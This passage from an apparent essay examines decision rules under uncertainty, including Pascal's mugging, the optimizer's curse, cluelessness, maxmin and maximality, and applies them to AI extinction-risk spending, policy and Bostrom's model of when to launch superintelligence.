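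Ordinary risk aversion also gives people more reason to worry about catastrophes. Under the same squaring rule, a 99% chance of safety gets a weight of 0.99², or about 98%, so the remaining 1% chance of disaster gets a weight of about 2%. Someone who dismissed tiny chances of terrible outcomes on principle would have to be risk-seeking, which Beckstead and Thomas find especially implausible.

*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) concludes that nobody can satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism in full generality. Each way of avoiding fanaticism also has drawbacks, but people may still prefer those drawbacks to handing over the wallet in Pascal's mugging.

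### Adjusting an unreliable estimate

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, accepted expected value as a method but questioned the numbers that people put into it. GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) starts with the example that a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars is probably not better than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The website BeerAdvocate adjusted for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average of 3.66. With that adjustment, three perfect reviews would give a score of 3.97, and 200 reviews averaging 4.75 would give 4.70.

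Karnofsky treats estimates of how much good an action does in the same way. Before seeing the estimate, a donor has a prior, a spread of beliefs about how much good such actions usually do. Suppose it is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The donor then sees an estimate *X* whose error is also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of *s*. Bayes' rule gives:

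adjusted estimate = *X* / (1 + *s*²)

Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics for GiveWell. If an estimate is so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2*X*, then *s* is about as large as *X*, and the formula becomes *X*/(1 + *X*²).

| Estimate *X* | Error *s* | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.099 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 0.000001 |

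A reliable estimate of 10 raises the donor's expectation from 0 to 5, but a wild guess of a million barely changes it. The mugger's offer is therefore worth less as he promises more.

This result depends heavily on the shape of the prior. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 gives a value above 10 a probability of less than one in 10²³, so the donor was already practically certain that no action could do that much good. Yet developing a vaccine can do thousands of times as much good as a typical action. If the donor uses a normal distribution for the logarithm of the value, very large values become much less surprising. For example, if typical actions vary by about one order of magnitude and the estimate's error is three orders, an estimate of 10³⁰ times the typical value would shrink to about 10³ times, and an estimate of 10⁶⁰ times to about 10⁶. A larger claim would again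 be worth more, unless the error grew with it.

*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) considers errors in the probability instead. Pascal expects to meet another mugger, who is equally likely to have a 10⁻¹⁶ or a 10⁻²⁰ chance of being honest, and Pascal can't tell which. The average chance is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, so if the mugger seems to have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance, Pascal should plan to halve it. An offer that looked worth 1.5 happy days would then be worth 0.75, and he should refuse. But the 100-day offer would still be worth 50. Allowing for such errors reduces an offer's value by a finite factor, so a mugger can always overcome it by promising more.

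Pascal's plan also has the bizarre result that he should refuse the more honest-looking mugger and pay the shiftier one. If the shiftier mugger seems to have only a 10⁻²⁰ chance of being honest, but promises enough to make the offer look worth 1.5 days, Pascal should use the average chance instead and value the offer at 7,500 days.

Unreliable estimates are a strong practical reason to distrust large expected values, but they don't refute fanaticism. Karnofsky's formula avoids Pascal's mugging only because its prior already rules out enormous values. To apply the formula to AI safety, donors would need a prior for how much good such work does, which means choosing past projects to compare it with. Karnofsky accepts that people can rarely make this adjustment with an explicit formula and must rely partly on intuition.

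### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Even if every estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, the highest is probably too high, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed. In 2006 James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse. Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates it with options whose true value is 0. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average 0.85 with three options, 1.54 with ten, and about 2.5 with 100.

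The curse favours speculative projects. Suppose a donor compares ten well-studied health programmes, whose estimates have an error of 1, with ten speculative projects, whose estimates have an error of 10. If all twenty are really worth 0, a speculative project will rank first more than 99% of the time, with an average score of about 15. Karnofsky's adjustment, with the same prior as before, would cut that score to 0.15, but would cut the best health programme's score only from 1.54 to 0.77.

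Muehlhauser recommends this kind of Bayesian adjustment, but Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) disputes that it is a practical solution. The adjustment requires a prior and the size of each estimate's error, which the donor may know even less well than the original estimates. If nobody can supply these, a donor can still ask how many options someone compared before choosing the impressive one.

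### Effects that may not last

Estimates of the far future's value can also be too high because events over millions of years may cancel the effects of what people do today. Tarsney, whose model compared spending on public health with spending on humanity's survival, calls these "exogenous nullifying events", according to *Paper summary*, a forum post about his paper on the epistemic challenge to longtermism. Research to prevent a catastrophic pandemic might save civilisation, only for a later disaster to destroy it. Or, if civilisation did die out, another intelligent species might eventually replace it, which would reduce the difference made by saving it.

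If the combined chance of such events is 1% per century, today's success has less than a one-in-10⁴³ chance of still making a difference in a million years. If the combined chance is one in a million per century, today's success has a 99% chance of still making a difference then. As with the future risk of extinction, nearly all of the expected value can therefore come from a small credence in the lower rate. Tarsney finds that the case for the research holds up well if people simply maximise expected value, but that it may depend on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. If it does, anyone who has rejected fanaticism can't rely on it.

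### Whether AI risk is a mugging

People who worry about AI can reply that their argument doesn't need tiny probabilities. The median AI expert in the 2022 tournament gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and Hinton gives 10–20% for a catastrophe. Pascal put the chance that his mugger would deliver what he promised at one in 10 quadrillion. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* says some people wrongly apply the term to any high-stakes case, whatever the probability.

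In the comments on Isaac King's forum post *Stop talking about p(doom)*, one reader argues that people take existential risk more seriously now because advocates for reducing it emphasise that the probability isn't minuscule. Another replies that p(doom) estimates tended to rise after many people had dismissed arguments based on 10³⁵ future lives. That timing is a fair reason to suspect motivated reasoning, but AI also improved much faster than most forecasters expected during those years, as the second reader partly concedes. Such progress would have raised honest estimates too.

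Even if the reply is right about the risk, a donor needs the probability that their own money prevents the catastrophe:

P(the money prevents it) = P(catastrophe without the money) × P(the money prevents it, if it would otherwise happen)

Greaves and MacAskill supposed that $1 billion of AI safety spending has at least a 1% chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. If every dollar contributes equally, each dollar adds at least 1 in 100 billion to that chance.

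| | If the risk is 0.1% | If the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion prevents a catastrophe | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| $10,000 prevents a catastrophe | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 million |

At a risk of 0.1%, the $1 billion programme is above Condorcet's threshold but below Buffon's. A $10,000 donation is far below both even at a risk of 10%. So a high p(doom) is a good answer to someone who thinks AI catastrophe is too unlikely to matter, but not to someone who thinks their own donation is too unlikely to matter.

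In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and a large number of cheap defences, each with a tiny chance of working. If each had a one-in-a-million chance, launching three million would have a 95% chance of stopping the asteroid. But if everyone ignored their own tiny chance, nobody would launch anything. Voters face a similar problem, since one vote hardly ever decides a national election. Kosonen concludes that people may need to consider the probability that they succeed together.

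A commenter on the forum summary of Kosonen's paper objects that donors control only their own money, so it is unclear why a group's probability should guide them. This is a serious problem for people who ignore small probabilities. People who maximise expected value don't need the group's probability, because a one-in-a-million chance of saving billions of people already justifies a cheap launch. Voting is also a weaker comparison for AI safety spending than it looks, because we know that votes together decide an election but not how much the spending, even in total, would reduce the risk.

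The argument for a donation doesn't need astronomical values such as 10⁵² lives either. Kosonen estimates that $10,000 spent on malaria nets saves 2.5 lives. With a 1-in-10-billion chance of preventing extinction, $10,000 spent on AI safety would save as many lives in expectation if 25 billion present and future lives were at stake, about three times the number of people now alive. With a 1-in-100-million chance, 250 million lives would be enough.

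But they depend on the 1% that Greaves and MacAskill supposed. If $1 billion had only a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen, then even with a p(doom) of 10%, a $10,000 donation would have a one-in-10¹⁵ chance of preventing one. Its chance of success would be only ten times the mugger's, and 2.5 × 10¹⁵ lives would have to be at stake for it to match the nets.

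In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub uses research on existential risk to ask for a free pint. He argues that everyday acts might very slightly affect humanity's future. If 10⁵² lives are at stake, even a one-in-10⁴⁰ chance that the pint saves them is worth a trillion lives, provided that refusing isn't just as likely to save them. Estimating p(doom) at 10% doesn't refute this argument, because the stranger can accept that figure and still needs only a tiny chance that the pint makes a difference.

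## Deciding when the probability is known only within a range

Governments have to decide what to do about AI before experts agree on p(doom). If a government has an imprecise credence (a set of probabilities instead of one), the policy with the highest expected value may differ from one probability in the set to another, so the government needs another rule for choosing.

### Two rules and two policies

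Suppose a government puts the risk that AI kills everyone at between 1% and 20%, and is considering two policies. A long pause in AI development would halve the risk, but delaying new medicines and other benefits would be as bad as losing 200 million lives. A law requiring safety tests would cut the risk by a tenth, at a cost equivalent to one million lives. With 8 billion people alive, the expected losses in millions of lives are:

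| Policy | If the risk is 1% | If the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 80 | 1,600 |
| Testing law | 73 | 1,441 |
| Long pause | 240 | 1,000 |

The *maxmin* rule is to choose the option with the best worst case. Every option does worst at 20%, where the pause loses the fewest lives, so the government should pause. The *maximality* rule permits any option that no other option beats at every probability in the range. The testing law is better than the pause at 1% and worse at 20%, so the government may choose either. Doing nothing is not permitted, because the testing law is better at every probability in the range.

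In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) objects that maxmin requires extreme pessimism. Here it makes the government act as though the risk were certainly 20%. If the top of the range were 5%, the pause would lose 400 million lives and the testing law 361 million, so the government should choose the law. The choice changes when the top of the range passes about 6.2%, and people with little evidence can't justify setting the endpoint that precisely. The answer can also change if officials compare gains over doing nothing instead of total losses. On that comparison, the law's worst case is a gain of 7 million lives and the pause's is a loss of 160 million, which would favour the law.

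Maximality doesn't require a preference between two options when the better one depends on which probability in the range is used, but it can permit too many choices. It would allow Sally to refuse both of Elga's bets on rain, even though taking both would guarantee her $5. Under maxmin, she would take both if she planned ahead.

Maximality can also permit an option that is never the best. Suppose a short pause would cut the risk by a quarter but lose 100 million lives. The testing law is better than the short pause at any risk below 8.25%, and the long pause is better than it at any risk above 5%, so at least one of them is always better. But no single alternative is better across the whole range, so maximality permits the short pause. A stricter rule, which Mogensen calls the *liberal* rule, permits only options that are best at one or more probabilities in the set. He thinks this rule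 has other faults, and that nobody has found a rule clearly better than maximality overall.

### When the stakes are enormous

Ruth has $10,000 to give away. Spending it on malaria nets would save about two lives. Funding AI safety research might slightly lower the risk of extinction, but it might also raise that risk, since making AI easier to control could make it more profitable and speed up the race to build more powerful systems. Across Ruth's set of probabilities, her donation's effect ranges from a one-in-a-trillion increase in the risk to a one-in-10-billion reduction.

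| Lives at stake | Worst expected effect | Best expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.008 lives lost | 0.8 lives saved |
| 10²⁴ | 1 trillion lives lost | 100 trillion lives saved |

If Ruth counts only people alive now, and only the lives that nets save directly, the nets are better at every probability in her range, so maximality requires her to buy them. If she uses Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, maximality permits either donation. Better evidence might not change this. If she learned enough to make both of her estimates a billion times smaller, the expected effect would still range from 1,000 lives lost to 100,000 saved. She would have to rule out nearly all possibility of harm before maximality required her to fund the research.

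### Cluelessness

The nets could also affect the distant future. Philosophers use the term *cluelessness* for the problem of comparing acts when nobody can foresee their most important effects. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves distinguishes a simple version of the problem, which she thinks is harmless, from a complex one.

In the simple version, somebody helps an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes when some of them conceive and therefore which children are born. One of those children might become a murderous dictator. The actual effects of helping her and not helping her probably don't cancel out, just as heads and tails rarely come out equal in a long series of coin tosses. After 100 tosses the totals differ by about 8 on average, and after 10,000 by about 80. But not helping her could just as easily lead to a dictator, so these possibilities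 cancel out in the expected value.

In the complex version, there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects, and it is unclear how to weigh them. Saving children from malaria may increase the population, or reduce it if parents have fewer children because they expect them to survive. A larger population could strain the environment or produce more inventions. Foreign charity might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide healthcare. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so nobody can assume they cancel out.

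Mogensen argues from maximality that a donor who cares only about doing good isn't required to prefer the Against Malaria Foundation to the Make-A-Wish Foundation if even one reasonable probability makes funding bed nets worse in the long run. The Against Malaria Foundation can save a young child's life for about $4,500, while Make-A-Wish spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a seriously ill child. But if a change of 10⁻²⁰ in extinction risk can be worth more than a billion lives, as in Bostrom's calculation, the long-run effects decide the comparison. Mogensen suspects that work on AI risk faces the same problem, because there is no good evidence that it achieves its ultimate aim.

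He admits he can't prove the range must be that wide. He is even inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are right, but he doesn't know of a decision theory that supports them without understating how uncertain the far future is.

Others think he understates it himself. In a series of essays on the subject, Anthony DiGiovanni stresses *unawareness*: people haven't thought of many of the possible outcomes and describe others only vaguely, so they can't assign sensible probabilities to either. *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal* similarly objects that Mogensen doesn't account for decisive considerations nobody has discovered yet. A donor can reserve some probability for "something I haven't thought of", but has no obvious way to tell whether it favours the nets or the wish.

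### Replies to cluelessness

Greaves notes that ordinary decisions have the same structure. People choosing a job or deciding whether to have children also have good reasons on each side and no agreed way of weighing them, yet most choose without feeling paralysed. So either donors worry too much, or conflicting reasons don't fully explain why they feel clueless. She also doubts that maximality describes the feeling well. If the rule permits both options, a clueless donor should feel no more troubled than someone choosing between two equally good meals.

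Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, treats the problem as one of low resilience. On this view, Ruth does have a fragile best guess about her donation, so she can use expected value again. But the answer may depend on a difference in confidence far too small for her to detect. If she is 50.1% confident that the research would save a trillion lives and 49.9% confident that it would lead to the loss of a trillion, its expected value is two billion lives. If the percentages are swapped, it is minus two billion.

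Another response is to reject maximality. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* questions whether it is the only or most plausible rule, and explores whether a set of probabilities can guide people even when the best option differs from one probability to another. If 95 members of a committee of 100 favour the nets, that seems to be some reason to buy them. But somebody must decide how much each member counts, and those weights could be as arbitrary as a single probability.

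Critics also point out that if the long-run effects of preventing malaria are so uncertain that a donor may ignore the lives saved, the donor may equally well pay to spread the disease. Few people would accept that conclusion, which is good evidence that the argument contains a mistake, but doesn't show where it is. The mistake may be the assumption that tiny changes in probability matter whenever the stakes are large enough, which people who reject fanaticism already deny.

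### A threshold without future generations

People can avoid much of the problem by counting only those alive now. Suppose a government values each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, and is deciding whether to spend $10 billion on reducing the risk of extinction. The lives are worth $8,000 trillion in total, so the spending pays if it cuts the risk by at least:

$10 billion ÷ $8,000 trillion = 0.00000125, or 1.25 in a million

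At that threshold the spending saves an expected 10,000 lives. A national government could get a similar answer by counting only its own citizens. For the United States, with about 340 million people valued at $10 million each, the threshold is about 3 in a million.

This calculation doesn't use the number of future lives, so nobody has to choose between 10¹⁴ and 10⁵⁸ or decide whether digital minds count. The exact value of p(doom) also matters less. The table shows what share of the risk the $10 billion would have to remove at several levels of p(doom). The last column applies a stricter test, whether the money would save as many lives as malaria nets would at $5,000 per life, if the net charities could use that much money at that price.

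| P(doom) | Share to remove for the spending to pay | Share to remove to match nets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 part in 80 | impossible |
| 0.38% | 1 part in 3,000 | 1 part in 15 |
| 3% | 1 part in 24,000 | 1 part in 120 |
| 10% | 1 part in 80,000 | 1 part in 400 |

The superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% therefore support the same decision if the spending would remove at least one part in 3,000 of the risk. That seems a modest requirement for a serious research programme, but we can only guess whether a programme would meet it. One reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that even the baseline for measuring the reduction is hard to define. Climate scientists can imagine a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions, but the equivalent for AI is harder to imagine because companies already work on making their systems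 controllable to meet customer demand.

The threshold also holds only if the money does more good than harm. If the spending could change the risk by anything from a cut of 2 in a million to an increase of 2 in a million, its expected value would range from 16,000 lives saved to 16,000 lost, and maximality would permit the government to spend the money or keep it. These numbers are still small enough for ordinary evidence and side benefits to affect the decision.

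### What a government owes the public

Spending $10 billion is very different from forbidding people to build or share AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". If it stopped companies from openly releasing their models, the people who would have benefited could fairly ask why, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% wouldn't give them reasons they could examine. The burden would also fall on some people much more than on others. Private organisations can still use such forecasts, because they don't have to justify themselves to the public in the same way.

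They worry especially about multiplying these probabilities by billions of lives. Even a 1% risk then seems to justify stopping AI development, although nobody can defend the 1% estimate. They want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They also want governments to respond faster to new evidence.

This standard is stricter than maximality. The testing law in the earlier example is better than doing nothing only if the risk is above 0.125%. If the risk were negligible, the law would need other benefits to be worth having, such as exposing security flaws or preventing fraud. Many safety measures plausibly have such benefits, which is a good reason to start with those measures.

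In a comment on the essay, Aryeh Englander accepts that the forecasts are unreliable but asks why this counts against restricting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. Englander replies that if nobody can estimate that risk, nobody can confidently make those claims either. He agrees that policies should help if the risk is negligible, but thinks they should also help if it is high.

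Englander's objection defeats the claim that uncertainty by itself favours leaving AI unrestricted. But a policy that helps across the whole range of risks can still be badly inadequate at one end of it. In the example, the testing law helps at every risk between 1% and 20%, yet at 20% the expected loss is still 1,441 million lives, 441 million more than under the pause.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the burden of proof isn't equal, because governments need a better reason to coerce people than to leave them alone. That is fair for choices that affect only the people who make them. But a company that builds a system that might kill everyone imposes a risk on people who haven't agreed to it, and preventing that is one of the most widely accepted uses of state power. The public could ask the company for a justification too. A p(doom) wouldn't be enough to justify either side's position,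 but the government or the company could publish its evidence and say what would change its mind.

### Life-years and the timing of superintelligence

Nick Bostrom, whose earlier calculations estimated that the future could hold up to 10⁵⁸ lives, leaves out future generations in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to be developed. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because without it everyone alive today will die of other causes within about a century.

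In the simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. A successful superintelligence would stop ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 97%

That is a break-even point for the average, not a risk Bostrom recommends taking. It depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the break-even risk would be 33%.

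People could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. But about 2.5% of them would die each year from ordinary causes, so waiting helps only if the risk falls quickly enough to make up for those deaths. If the risk starts at *p* and falls at a continuous rate *r*, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the best delay is:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

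If the result is negative, people should launch at once. The table gives some of the optimal delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. A discount rate of 3% means people value a year of life 3% less for each year they have to wait for it.

| Yearly fall in risk | Discount rate | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | 14.3 years |
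| 1% | 3% | launch at once | launch at once | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| 10% | none | launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 10% | 3% | launch at once | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| 50% | none | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The advice therefore depends on a probability that nobody knows precisely. If risk falls by 10% a year and there is no discounting, people should launch at once if the risk is below 18.6% and wait if it is above. Hinton's range of 10–20% includes that threshold. For someone whose range is 5% to 50%, every delay from zero to 9.4 years is best for some probability in that range, so the liberal rule permits all of them. Maxmin selects a delay of 9.4 years, because a 50% risk is the worst case for every delay.

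The rate of safety progress matters just as much and is no easier to estimate. With a starting risk of 50% and no discounting, the advice is to wait 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10% a year, but to launch at once if it falls by 1% a year. Adding the 3% discount rate to the slower case changes the advice to waiting 29 years.

Bostrom acknowledges that the best date also differs between people. Those who are old or ill have less to lose and less time to wait than the young and healthy. This raises the problem of legitimacy again, because whoever chose the date would impose it on people with good reasons to want a different one.

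The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, and calls that position abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom writes that the analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy. One critic in the paper's forum discussion says the calculation leaves out almost every moral and practical problem, but expects people to quote it in favour of acceleration anyway. The reply there is that ethics may be complicated enough to need studying one part at a time. That is a reasonable defence of the model, but it also means the model covers too little to be used for choosing a launch date.

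Bostrom suggests moving quickly until the technology is available, then perhaps pausing briefly before using it fully, when researchers could test the real system. He warns that a badly managed pause could push development into secret or less careful projects, or let computing power build up, making later progress more sudden. Allowing for these effects would change the first example in this section. If the long pause might do anything from halving the risk to raising it by a tenth, its worst expected loss would be 1,960 million lives, and maxmin would favour the testing law.

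In a later model, Bostrom has people decide whether to launch as test results come in, instead of fixing a date in advance. He represents their ignorance by giving equal weight to seven starting risks between 1% and 99%, which amounts to a single credence of 50%. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years. This policy responds to evidence, as Narayanan and Kapoor want, and can become stricter if the danger proves high, as Englander wants. But the tests Bostrom models are better at identifying clearly terrible systems than at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one.
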